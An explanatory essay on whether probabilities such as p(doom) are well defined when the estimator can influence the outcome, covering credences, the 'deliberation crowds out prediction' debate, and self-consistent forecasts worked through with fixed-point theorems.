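# Are probabilities well defined for events you take part in, and what follows when the stakes are catastrophic?

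## What does it mean to give a probability to an event you can influence?

When people give probabilities for dice, weather or life insurance, they usually have no influence on the outcome. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain does not affect whether it rains. But the people who estimate the chance of a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by artificial intelligence (AI) often include officials, scientists and company staff whose own decisions make the disaster more or less likely. Their estimates may also change what other people do. Some critics conclude that such probabilities are not only hard to estimate but not well defined, so there is no correct number to find. This matters because the same estimates are used to argue for costly or drastic measures, where a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss still gives a large expected loss.

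The dispute became widely known in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. People informally call such a figure p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Whether it means anything depends on several questions that people tend to confuse, and a few definitions help to distinguish them.

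### The basic tools

The standard mathematical account, which the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, starts from a probability space, written (Ω, F, P). Ω is the set of all possible outcomes, exactly one of which occurs. F is a collection of sets of outcomes, and these sets are the events. For one roll of a die, Ω is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and "an even number" is the event {2, 4, 6}. F has to contain Ω itself, the complement of every event in it and the union of any sequence of events in it. P then gives each event a number, subject to three axioms:

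1. No event has a negative probability.
2. The whole set Ω has probability 1.
3. If no two events in a sequence can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities.

The axioms of probability fix how probabilities must fit together, but leave almost entirely open what the numbers are or what they measure. If each face of a die has probability 1/6, for example, then an even number must have probability 1/2. But a loaded die that lands on six half the time, and on each other face a tenth of the time, satisfies the axioms equally well.

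Probabilities are commonly taken to measure frequencies, physical chances or credences. A frequency is a proportion in a record of cases. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this example with p(doom) because anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. A physical chance is a feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, such as a radioactive atom's 1/2 chance of decaying within its half-life. A credence is a person's degree of belief. If someone tosses a fair coin and covers it, the outcome is already settled, but an onlooker's credence in heads is still 1/2.

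p(doom) is a credence. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* makes the point that a person who gives 20% does not mean that doom has followed in a fifth of similar cases. According to Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, of existential hazards, credences dominate research on threats to human survival. On this approach a researcher starts from a prior, her degree of belief before the evidence, and revises it as evidence comes in. The result is subjective, but she owes others her reasons, and they can challenge them.

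Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

The probability of a six given an even number is (1/6) / (1/2), or 1/3. The formula gives no value when P(B) is zero, so someone who is certain she will not do something cannot use it to work out what would follow if she did.

An unconditional probability is an average of conditional ones. Suppose that governments will either sign a treaty restricting some dangerous line of research or fail to, and that an analyst puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% with the treaty and 20% without it. If she thinks the treaty as likely as not, then

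P(catastrophe) = (0.5 × 0.02) + (0.5 × 0.20) = 0.11.

A colleague who thinks the treaty is useless, and puts the danger at 11% whether or not it is signed, reports the same 11%, even though they disagree about nearly everything a government would want to know. They differ on the risk difference, written Δp, which is the change in the probability of an outcome from doing one act instead of another. On the first analyst's estimates, signing lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, assuming the treaty itself causes the reduction. Her colleague thinks signing doesn't change the risk.

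Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays £60 if a fair die shows six has an expected value of £10. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applies the same arithmetic to extinction. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. His 0.1% is a risk difference, so the product is the same whether the probability falls from 10.1% to 10% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the calculation can be done without settling on a p(doom).

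### A vague term

The term "P(doom)" began as an in-joke. L'Express, in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, follows the New York Times in tracing it to a Boston programmer in 2009, and credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with spreading it. Yudkowsky has, however, objected to trading such numbers. The term became prominent in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. By September 2026 it was "suddenly mainstream", according to Harford's Financial Times column *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

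People who use the term "p(doom)" often have different events in mind. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (Isaac King, 2024) lists some of them: AI kills us within five to ten years, AI kills us within 80 to 200 years, or we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Only the last two readings give conditional probabilities. The meaning of "doom" also varies. If it means extinction, someone who expects AI to kill nearly everybody but keep a few thousand people alive can truthfully report a p(doom) of about zero.

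A forecast's deadline can easily change when someone repeats it. Hubinger said "within the next decade". In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk, otherwise a careful critic of the number, quotes him and a few lines later restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". The same date appears in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The shorter deadline raises the implied annual risk, since a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, while over four years it is about 2.6% a year.

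Harford describes how Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, removes this kind of vagueness. He ties the forecast to something measurable, sets a deadline and waits. Waiting is not much use when the event is everyone's death, as Harford says, but the first two steps still work. For example, one question in a project that Tetlock has joined is how likely AI is to cause the loss of 10% of the world's population by 2030 and by 2050. Agreeing on a description like that removes the vagueness, but not the problem that people can influence the event.

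### "Zimbabwe", divorce and fatalism

Critics of p(doom) illustrated this problem in 2026 with a precisely defined event. What is the probability that you will say "Zimbabwe" aloud to yourself in the next sixty seconds? A hidden observer could sensibly estimate it, but you can simply decide, so it is more useful to ask yourself whether you want to say the word. On this view, a person can be right about the future either by finding out what will happen or by deciding what will happen, and probability is a tool for finding out. Using it for her own decisions would mean treating her conduct as something she observes rather than chooses.

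Their other example concerns a marriage. One spouse tells the other that they have an 8% chance of divorcing within five years. The other takes this as a lack of commitment and answers with 14%, the first then raises their own estimate, and the exchange of honest estimates helps to end the marriage. Neither spouse controls the outcome alone, and the damage comes from announcing the figure. The "Zimbabwe" case involves a different mechanism, so the two need separate treatment.

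The critics argued from these examples that giving a bare probability of disaster encourages fatalism, because it makes the outcome seem good, bad or a matter of luck, and in each case acting seems pointless. They had met people whose p(doom) was low because they expected humanity to see the danger and slow down. A listener may take the low number as a reason not to slow down. In the treaty example, an analyst who is 95% confident that governments will sign reports a risk of about 3%. If a government drops the treaty because of that figure, it faces the 20% risk she estimated without a treaty.

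The charge identifies a real misuse of the probability, but that misuse is an old fallacy about action and does not prove that there is no such probability. Ancient philosophers called it the idle argument, according to which a sick man need not call a doctor because he will either recover or not. The Stoic Chrysippus answered, as Cicero reports, that fate may include both the doctor's visit and the recovery. In modern terms, the man's overall probability of recovering does not measure the difference the doctor makes. The 3% in the treaty case is a good average, but the government was wrong to use it as the probability of catastrophe given no treaty.

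Defenders of p(doom) replied that a person's credence already takes account of what she will do. One of them put the probability that he would say "Zimbabwe" close to zero, since he was typing, alone in the room, and had no reason to speak. He had already taken into account that he could say it. The critics agreed that a person can have a probability for something she controls, but they held that the near-zero figure comes from a choice already made, and that someone who overlooks this will mistake her own decision for a discovery about the world.

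That leaves less disagreement than the slogans suggest. The reply is strong when the estimator has already decided what to do, or when she has little influence over the event, which some defenders thought was true of almost everyone. It is weaker when she is undecided and uses the probability to decide. If she infers what she will do from her credence, and bases her credence on what she will do, a high credence and a low one can each be self-supporting.

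It also matters whether an estimate accounts for human reactions, and many don't. Beard and colleagues acknowledge that assessing a risk can change it, since people who take a threat more seriously may work harder against it, and they consider this a problem in many fields of risk analysis. Their solution is to read risk estimates as assuming "business as usual", with people continuing to mitigate the risk about as much as they did when the assessor made the estimate. They suspect that this generally overstates the danger because it leaves out future inventions and policies, though economic growth could also make global systems more fragile. Such an estimate is a conditional probability with an unstated condition. If business as usual means no treaty, the analyst's 20% and her 3% describe the same opinion, but a reader who saw the two figures side by side would think that two people disagreed.

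### What the axioms allow

The axioms of probability don't refer to the person who assigns the probabilities, so they allow events that involve her. In the "Zimbabwe" case, Ω can have two outcomes, "she speaks" and "she stays silent". If the first has probability x, for any x from 0 to 1, and the second has probability 1 − x, every axiom holds. A richer space can have outcomes that specify what she does, what forecast she publishes, how others respond and whether the catastrophe happens.

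Credences can satisfy the probability axioms even in a contrived case. Imagine a device that reads a woman's credences and lights a lamp exactly when her credence that it will light is below 1/2. A credence of 0.3 breaks no axiom, provided that she gives 0.7 to the lamp's staying dark. The difficulty arises if we also assume that she knows how the device works and what her own credence is. Then at 0.3 she can deduce that the lamp will light, and ought to be certain of it. But if she is certain of it, the lamp stays dark. The assumption that she knows both things leaves her with no stable credence.

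So anyone who holds that a probability is ill defined because the estimator takes part in the event needs another premise. It might be that a credence must be able to guide bets, that a published forecast must still be correct after people react to it, or that the fact that one is alive to look at the evidence must be weighed in a certain way. Such premises can be reasonable, but they need their own defense and lead to different conclusions.

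### Four meanings of "not well defined"

The strongest complaint is that no probability fits the constraints. The lamp is one example. For another, suppose governments relax whenever an official agency puts the chance of disaster below 50%, which makes the true chance 60%, and act whenever the forecast is 50% or more, which lowers the true chance to 10%. Every forecast the agency could publish is then wrong. Arguments about self-defeating forecasts assert this kind of failure. Philosophers who deny that a deciding agent has any act credence, meaning a credence that she will perform an act she is still deciding on, assert it for a different reason. They hold that no number could do what a credence is supposed to do, partly because of what happens when people bet on their own acts.

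In other cases, the problem is that several probabilities fit. Suppose the couple in the divorce example would stay committed if told their chance of divorce was 2%, making 2% accurate, but would give up if told it was 60%, making 60% accurate. Both forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that they are still correct after people react to them. A counselor could not choose between them by gathering more evidence about the couple, because the evidence already supports both, and announcing either one would help decide the outcome. Arguments about self-fulfilling forecasts concern this problem, as does the case of the undecided person whose confidence that she will act gives her a reason to act. The problem is narrower than the freedom that the probability axioms leave to everyone. The axioms permit any probability of rain tomorrow, but in that case weather records narrow the choice.

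A probability can also depend on a disputed convention. People may agree on the event and all the evidence but reach different numbers because they use different rules for turning evidence into a probability. The best-known example is the doomsday argument, which estimates how long humanity will last from our own place in the sequence of all humans. Beard and colleagues found published versions ranging from a chance below 2.5% that humanity will not survive another 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it will not survive the next century. The gap depends on which form of the argument an author uses and on assumptions about how many humans there will ever be. Disputes about self-locating credence (credence about who, where or when one is) are mostly of this kind, including those in which the evidence depends on the observer's survival or on her own plan. Unlike the vagueness of "doom", a disputed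 convention can remain a problem after everyone has agreed on the event and the deadline.

The last and most modest meaning is that the probability has a value but nobody is in a position to know it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned of AI's dangers, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added, as Harford reports, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 reissue of their 2024 essay. They argue that these figures, unlike almost every other forecast a policymaker sees, come from no validated model or method, and that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to explain where it came from. Scarce evidence also gives the prior more weight than it would have elsewhere,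 so two careful people can look at the same facts and still disagree widely. These problems limit how accurately anyone can estimate such risks, but they don't depend on our ability to influence the outcome. They would apply just as well to a poorly understood danger from deep space that nobody could do anything about.

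## Can a person who is still deciding give a probability to her own choice?

Some philosophers hold that a person who is deciding what to do has no probability for what she will do. On this view, a diner choosing between red and white wine cannot rationally be 70% confident that she will order the red. The waiter can be, and so could she before she started thinking about it. Isaac Levi, one of the view's main defenders, summarized it as "deliberation crowds out prediction." If he is right, an official deciding whether to permit a dangerous experiment has no probability for permitting it, and may also have none for anything that depends on her decision, including a catastrophe.

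Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that people do not have subjective probabilities for things under their own control, and wrote that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to assume they do. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, quotes the remark and replies that he does not find it absurd.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two meanings of the slogan. His weak thesis is that a person choosing among options gives none of them a probability of 0 or 1. His strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. If a diner is still deciding and is 70% confident that she will order red wine, her confidence is consistent with the weak thesis but not the strong one.

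Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, objected that the weak thesis is false as Rabinowicz states it, though for a trivial reason. A diner who is sure she will order one of the two wines gives probability 1 to "red or white", and that is a prediction about her choice. Probability 0 also doesn't always mean that something is ruled out. If a fair coin is tossed forever, it is logically possible that the proportion of heads never settles at one half, although the probability of this is 0. Levi's own weak thesis is therefore that a deliberator must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she is certain of excludes it. He keeps the strong thesis in a strict form, on which she allows no probability at all for her own act, whereas someone very unsure about an event might allow any probability from 0 to 1.

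### A bet on dinner

The best-known argument for the strong thesis starts from a common way of measuring credences. If someone will pay up to 70p, and no more, for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.7. Now suppose that a woman is choosing between a French dinner, worth 10 to her, and an Italian one, worth 12. Someone offers her a bet that costs 5*p* and pays 5 if she eats French, where *p* is a number between 0 and 1. Her options are then worth the following:

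| | Eat French | Eat Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 15 − 5*p* | 12 − 5*p* |
| Refuse it | 10 | 12 |

She should refuse the bet if she is going to eat Italian and take it if she is going to eat French. Since she hasn't decided, she compares 15 − 5*p* with 12, where *p* is her probability of eating Italian, and accepts whenever *p* is below 0.6.

If the bet were on rain, the threshold of 0.6 would be her credence. Here it depends only on the values of the two dinners and the size of the prize. It would be the same even if she had been all but certain, before the offer, that she would eat Italian. As Spohn saw, she accepts if the net gain makes the French dinner worth more to her than the Italian one. If the bet pays *S* and costs *pS*, she accepts when *p* is below 1 − 2/*S*, which is 0.5 for a prize of 4 and 0.9 for a prize of 20.

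Levi concluded that her betting rate for the Italian dinner is 1, because she prefers that dinner anyway and can safely buy a bet on it at any price below the full prize. If we took both rates as credences, she would be 60% confident of eating French and 100% confident of eating Italian.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why the method fails. A bet on her own present act just attaches a prize to that act, so her response shows whether she prefers the act with the prize to the alternative, not what she expects to do. They compare Frank Ramsey's 1926 theory of credence to a bank of switches. A person is free to set the switches as she likes, and an observer works out what she believes from the settings. Because the settings are the data, the theory cannot also attribute to her a belief about how she will set them.

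Rabinowicz objects that the woman should pay for the bet on French only if she is confident that she will then eat French. If she suspects that the smell of the Italian kitchen will change her mind, she may lose her money. But the weak thesis rules out confidence that amounts to certainty about her own choice. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow lorry, who may be willing to swerve and accelerate but had better not accelerate if she doubts that she will swerve. Levi answered that the woman chooses the bet and the dinner together, and that if she doubts she will carry out this combined plan, it is not among her options. On this view, someone who considers the bet by itself and wonders which dinner she will end up eating is predicting her choice and no longer deliberating about it.

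Rabinowicz shows that the argument works even if she isn't certain she would eat French after taking the bet. She only has to think she probably would, and the offer then raises the probability it was meant to measure. This version may also rule out credences about future choices, which Levi wants to allow, because a bet today on next month's dinner would give her a reason to eat French then. One way out is to imagine that she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it. That preserves her credence about next month's dinner, but not about a dinner she is choosing now, because she has no time to forget.

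Rabinowicz accepts that if credences are betting rates, a deliberating agent has none for her options. He and Hájek both conclude that credences are not betting rates. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, describes offering the agent a bet as a disturbing measurement, one that changes what it measures. This seems right. A thermometer that heats the water is no use, but the water had a temperature before the thermometer went in. Offering a bet can disturb other credences too. When a stranger offers to bet against a horse, a sensible person wonders what he knows, but that doesn't show she had no opinion of the horse before the offer.

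Rabinowicz describes a betting arrangement that would not affect her motives. She agrees to a price for a bet on French before learning whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. If her credence in French is 0.1 and the price is a tenth of the prize, she expects to break even on either side. At any other price, one side has an expected loss. If she has no idea which side she will get, and judges by the worse of the two, she will agree only to the price that matches her credence. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, and that other rules for choosing under uncertainty give other results. The method is hopeless in practice, but it shows that an act credence can be tied to some disposition to bet. The betting argument therefore persuades only someone who, like Ramsey, defines a credence by the ordinary bets it leads a person to accept.

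### What would an act credence be for?

Spohn had a simpler argument, which he later said is what makes the thesis so plausible. The expected value of an act A depends only on the probability of each outcome given A and how much the person values that outcome, not on the probability of A. The woman eats Italian because 12 is more than 10, however likely she thought she was to do so. Levi agrees and calls act credences a "useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation. He stresses that neither he nor Spohn thinks it is contradictory to have them, unless one adds further assumptions.

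Levi's main assumption is that rules of rational choice should sometimes forbid something. Suppose a woman's act credences are also her fair betting rates. By the reasoning about the Italian dinner, she must then be certain that she will choose a best option. But under Levi's weak thesis, an option she is certain not to take is no longer open to her. So only the best options are open, and a rule that she must choose one of them forbids nothing. Levi gives up act credences to avoid this result.

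Hájek rejects several of the steps. He argues that a rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain that she will pick a best option, she may need time to work out which it is, and until then the others remain possible. And a diner who is certain that she won't order the white is still able to order it. Herrmann sides with Levi on this last point. In his view, an ability to do what one is certain one won't do is an extra power that has no place in a person's own theory of the world. But he thinks Levi's argument applies only at the end of deliberation, when the person has taken everything into account. Until then, her credences can change as she learns more about her options. Herrmann uses this to define control. Roughly, a person sees an act as under her control if learning something that makes it more attractive also raises her probability for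 it. On that definition, act credences are useful because they distinguish her acts from other events.

Rabinowicz answers Spohn more directly, arguing that even if act credences were useless, that would be no reason to discard them. A woman may have had good evidence at breakfast about what she would choose at dinner, and starting to think about dinner does not undermine that evidence. The credences may also save her effort, because she need not spend long on an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to take. In a few unusual decisions, the ranking of the options also depends on her act credences.

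The decision theorist James Joyce defends act credences, but he concedes the point that Spohn and Levi care about most, that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should." He thinks we need credences about our own decisions to explain how those decisions cause our acts and what it is to regard an act as up to us. Herrmann reports that Joyce takes these beliefs to be self-fulfilling. A woman's confidence that she will decide on the Italian dinner helps to make it true, so she may disregard evidence about her past habits, which her decision will make irrelevant. Liu and Price argue that Joyce's disagreement with Levi is mostly about words, because Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief and gives it a probability, while Ramsey and Levi keep intentions and beliefs apart. Liu and Price seem right as far as practical advice goes, since Joyce and Levi would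 both tell the diner to ignore, when choosing, how likely she is to choose the Italian.

### The diner and the waiter

Hájek's positive argument is that the strong thesis has strange consequences, some of which concern how credences change over time. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, a person who learns something should make her new credence in a proposition equal to her old credence in it given what she has learned. Suppose that at noon the diner has a credence of 1/2 that she will order red wine. At seven she starts to deliberate and, if the thesis is true, that credence disappears. A minute later she decides, and a credence close to 1 or 0 takes its place. She gave up the 1/2 without learning anything that counted against it. The thesis also conflicts with the reflection principle, under which a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences she expects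 to have later. If at noon she foresees that she will have no credence at seven, there is nothing to average, and her 1/2 violates the principle.

Hájek also finds it odd that the waiter should be able to judge how likely she is to order the red when she herself can't. She knows her own habits at least as well as he does, and she can detect a slight leaning towards the red that nobody else can see. Hájek argues that if either of them should lack a credence, it is the waiter.

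Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are ordinary. (Their title plays on Hájek's acronym for the thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) They imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler was guilty. She found new evidence over lunch and is still thinking it through. A constable who reported that Marple *is* 75% confident would mislead his superiors, but he has no better figure to give them. Anyone who takes time to revise an opinion goes through such a period, and conditionalization and the reflection principle leave it out only because they describe reasoners who revise instantly.

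This considerably weakens Hájek's complaint about vanishing credences, but it doesn't establish the strong thesis. Marple could keep the 75% in mind, marked as under review, and Liu and Price allow that one might still call it a credence. The gap would also shrink if she thought faster. They therefore add a second argument, from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your mind. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the question about your belief to the question about the weather. Liu and Price think the same holds for action. Suppose the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether she will have toast tomorrow and whether she expects to. The guest can't order tomorrow's toast yet, but she can predict that she will want it. If the owner asks both questions about *today's* toast,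 the second becomes the same as the first, and the guest can answer it only by deciding.

So a person who is deliberating can come to know what she will do by making up her mind. Deliberation crowds out the other route, which is to infer her choice from evidence about herself, as the waiter does. This is a better answer to Hájek than the comparison with Marple. The diner, unlike the waiter, gets to settle the matter, and that is different from having more evidence about it. Liu and Price grant that the conclusion depends on what one means by an agent, a credence and deliberation. Their agent is whoever takes responsibility for the decision. If she carries a phone that predicts her breakfasts, she can read a probability off it at any time, but in their view the phone is not part of the agent.

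Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks that Hájek missed the most plausible version of the thesis, partly because ordering wine is too easy an example. Her own example, taken from Berislav Marušić, is a woman who is considering a marathon and has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on her as on a reliable runner who can take part only if she wins a place in a lottery, with a 30% chance. But sticking to the training is up to the first woman, and treating it as a lottery is a mistake that may cause her to fail. She shouldn't ignore the 30% either, because it is evidence that the training will be hard and that she should arrange some help. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. She suspects that this requires no probability gaps, but she only sketches the attitude the woman should have,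 which might be more confidence than her record supports or the same estimate held less firmly.

The decisions behind many forecasts of catastrophe resemble the marathon example more than the wine example. A government that promises to shut down a dangerous program at the first warning sign may find that promise hard to keep, so its record is worth knowing. A defender of the strong thesis can accept this, because the present choice is whether to start the program. Keeping the promise is a later act, and Levi allows people to predict their own later acts just as they predict other people's. Ramsey had already noted that one can ask, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by treating one's future self as someone separate.

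### How far the gap spreads

If the strong thesis is true, a deliberating agent has no act credence. Hájek points out that she will then lack other credences too. He imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, where his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he had a credence of 0.3 that she will worry, he would be committed to a credence of 0.3 that he will go to Iraq. By the strong thesis he has no credence that he will go, so he can have none that she will worry, although he isn't deciding whether she worries.

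The same thing happens when the connection is only a matter of probability. Take an official who is deciding whether to permit an experiment that might start an epidemic. She puts the probability of an epidemic at 5% if she permits it and 1% if she refuses, because the disease might also emerge naturally. If *a* is her credence that she will permit it, then

P(epidemic) = 0.05*a* + 0.01(1 − *a*) = 0.01 + 0.04*a*.

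If she now says that the probability of an epidemic is 2%, *a* has to be 0.25. Rabinowicz gives the general formula, for any act A and any event E:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)].

If an event's probability given that a person acts differs from its probability given that she doesn't, her credence in the act can be calculated from those two probabilities and her credence in the event. So a person who has no credence in her act cannot have an exact credence in any event whose probability depends on it. Spohn and Levi accept this consequence. So do Liu and Price, who say that if Marple thinks a guilty butler would strike again, she has no settled view on whether there will be another murder while she is rethinking his guilt.

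The people with the most influence over a catastrophe would be unable, while deciding, to say exactly how likely it is, but they may still be able to give a useful range. Whatever value *a* takes between 0 and 1, the official's formula gives a probability of epidemic between 1% and 5%. Rabinowicz suggests that a set of credences with gaps should be consistent, meaning that the gaps could be filled without breaking the laws of probability. Every way of filling the official's gaps gives a figure in that range, so she can reject an estimate of 10% without first predicting her own decision. In Hájek's holiday example, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, but only because his conditional probabilities are 0 and 1.

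The range is also useful. Suppose someone offers her ministry an insurance policy that pays £100 million if there is an epidemic. Judged by expected money alone, the policy is worth buying at £500,000 and not worth buying at £8 million, whatever she decides about the experiment. At £3 million it is worth buying only if she permits the experiment, so she should decide about the experiment first.

All this assumes that she can have the conditional probabilities without an act credence. The usual definition of P(epidemic | permit) seems to rule this out, because it divides by P(permit), which she doesn't have. But the two sides largely agree that she can. Ramsey thought it obvious that one can have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without any definite degree of belief in *p*. Hájek, who has long argued against the usual definition, points out that the probability of anything given itself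 should be 1 even if it has no probability of its own. And Levi's theory of choice uses conditional probabilities of this kind to evaluate each option by what is likely to follow from it. But Levi's official must avoid conditional probabilities that run the other way. If she also had a credence that she had permitted the experiment, given that an epidemic occurred, she could combine it with the 5% and the 1% to calculate her act credence.

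A strict follower of Levi might still object to the range, since Levi allows the deliberator no probabilities for her act, not even a wide spread of them. But the range from 1% to 5% contains no information about what she will do. It is compatible with any credence from 0 to 1 that she will permit the experiment, and one can read it as just the lower and the higher of her two conditional probabilities. If she instead said that the probability of an epidemic was between 2% and 3%, she would imply that her credence in permitting the experiment was between 25% and 50%, which the strong thesis forbids. So the epidemic has no exact probability while she is deciding, but the conditional probabilities still set bounds on it.

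The gap between the two bounds is the risk difference, Δp, between a person's options, provided that her decision itself causes that difference. The gap therefore grows with her influence over the risk. For the official, it is four percentage points. A citizen deciding whether to sign a petition may think that her signature changes the risk by one part in a billion, so for her the two bounds agree to any precision she could use. The gap is much wider for a president deciding whether to bring the treaty of the earlier example into force, with a risk of 2% if she does and 20% if she does not. The analyst could report 11% because someone else was making the decision, but the president has only the two separate figures while she deliberates.

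The gap can also extend to events that a person doesn't influence, if they are correlated with her choice. Hájek imagines a twin who faces the same decision and will choose as he does. If he has no credence about his own choice, he has none about his twin's, even though neither choice causes the other. An official might likewise believe that her counterparts abroad reason much as she does. Permitting the experiment would then be evidence that they will permit theirs, and the risk given her permission might be 15%, even if her own laboratory accounts for only four percentage points of that.

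How far the gap extends in time depends on which acts the thesis covers. If it covers only the present choice, the official can estimate how she and her successors will behave later, given what she does now, and include that estimate in the 5% and the 1%. Spohn considered extending the thesis to all of a person's future acts but later dropped the idea. Under that version she could not predict her later conduct, so the bounds would have to run from the risk under the safest course she might follow over the years to the risk under the most reckless. Rabinowicz would find it "deeply worrying" if the argument led there, since people could then never predict what they will do.

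The bounds also widen if one treats a whole society as the deliberator. If someone asks what "we" will do about a danger, and regards every part of the answer as still up for decision, her bounds run from the risk if everybody acts well to the risk if everybody acts badly. For a danger that people create themselves, that range may cover most of the scale from 0 to 1. But each actual person decides only on her own contribution, and under the strong thesis she can still predict what everyone else will do, except to the extent that she takes her own choice as a sign of theirs.

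## Is there a consistent forecast when the forecast changes the outcome?

An analyst who has no part in a decision can still influence it by publishing a forecast. If she announces a 30% chance of catastrophe and governments respond with precautions, 30% may turn out too high. If she lowers the figure to allow for the precautions, governments may take fewer of them, and the lower figure may be too low. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a prediction can make it false.

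Let f(p) be the chance of catastrophe once people believe the forecast p. The forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p, which is where the graph of f meets the diagonal. There may be one such forecast, several or none, depending on how people respond.

Morgenstern's conclusion fails whenever the response is continuous, meaning that f has no sudden jumps. To see why, let g(p) = f(p) − p. Since f(p) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so g(0) = f(0) is at least 0 and g(1) = f(1) − 1 is at most 0. Because g is also continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1. At that p, f(p) = p, so the forecast is self-consistent.

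The result extends to several forecasts at once. Suppose an agency publishes probabilities for a war, a pandemic and a financial crisis, and each figure may affect all three outcomes. The three published probabilities are a point in a cube, and the probabilities after people react are also a point in that cube. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. So if the resulting probabilities vary continuously with the published ones, at least one set of three forecasts is still correct after people have reacted to all of them.

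Two papers published in 1954 used fixed-point theorems to answer Morgenstern. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about social and economic predictions. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leading candidate or to the one who is behind. Both papers proved that a correct public forecast can exist. Perdomo points out that neither explained how to find one efficiently.

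### When alarm makes people careful

Suppose f(p) = 0.5 − 0.4p, so the risk is 50% if nobody believes in the danger and 10% if everybody is certain of it. Setting f(p) equal to p gives 1.4p = 0.5, so the only self-consistent forecast is about 0.357.

An analyst who starts at 50% and keeps correcting her forecast will publish 30%, then 38%, 34.8% and 36.1%. Each correction is 0.4 times the size of the one before, so her forecasts quickly approach 35.7%, though they never reach it exactly.

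Her original 50% was a good estimate of what the risk would be if nobody worried about it. Once she publishes it and people believe it, the risk falls to 30%, and she may look like an alarmist. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then seems wrong in hindsight.

### When a government acts at a threshold

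Suppose a government facing a 30% risk acts only if the forecast is at least 20%, and acting cuts the risk to 5%. No forecast is self-consistent, as in the earlier example of governments that relax when the forecast is below 50%. The existence proof doesn't apply because f jumps from 0.30 to 0.05 when the forecast reaches 0.20.

The government could remove the problem by randomizing. If it acts with probability *q* when the forecast is exactly 20%, the risk is then

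0.05*q* + 0.30(1 − *q*) = 0.30 − 0.25*q*,

which equals 0.20 when *q* is 0.4. Under that rule, 20% is a correct forecast.

Few governments would decide whether to act by lottery, but the analyst's own uncertainty about the threshold can have the same effect. Suppose she thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 15% and 25%. As her forecast rises through that range, her credence that the government will act rises steadily from 0 to 1. Her estimate of the resulting risk is now continuous, and it matches the forecast at about 19.3%. She can publish that figure and believe it, though someone who knew the true threshold would disagree with her.

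She would not find the consistent forecast by simple trial and error, revising each forecast to match the risk it produces. In that range, each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers the risk by 2.5 points, so every correction overshoots. If she began at 20%, she would move to 17.5%, 23.75% and 8.1%, and then alternate between 30% and 5%. An observer might wrongly conclude from this that no consistent forecast exists.

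The government's rule is also odd. Acting lowers the risk by 25 percentage points whatever the analyst publishes, so the government should compare that reduction with the cost of acting. The analyst could avoid the difficulty by publishing two conditional figures, 30% without action and 5% with it.

### When alarm makes things worse

Alarm can also increase a danger. If two rival states each arm faster as war seems more likely, a forecast of war may help to cause it. Suppose that

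f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9(3p² − 2p³).

The risk of war is 5% if everyone is sure of peace and 95% if everyone is sure of war, and it rises fastest in the middle. Setting f(p) = p and factoring gives

(p − 0.5)(1.8p² − 1.8p + 0.1) = 0,

which has three solutions, at about 0.059, 0.5 and 0.941.

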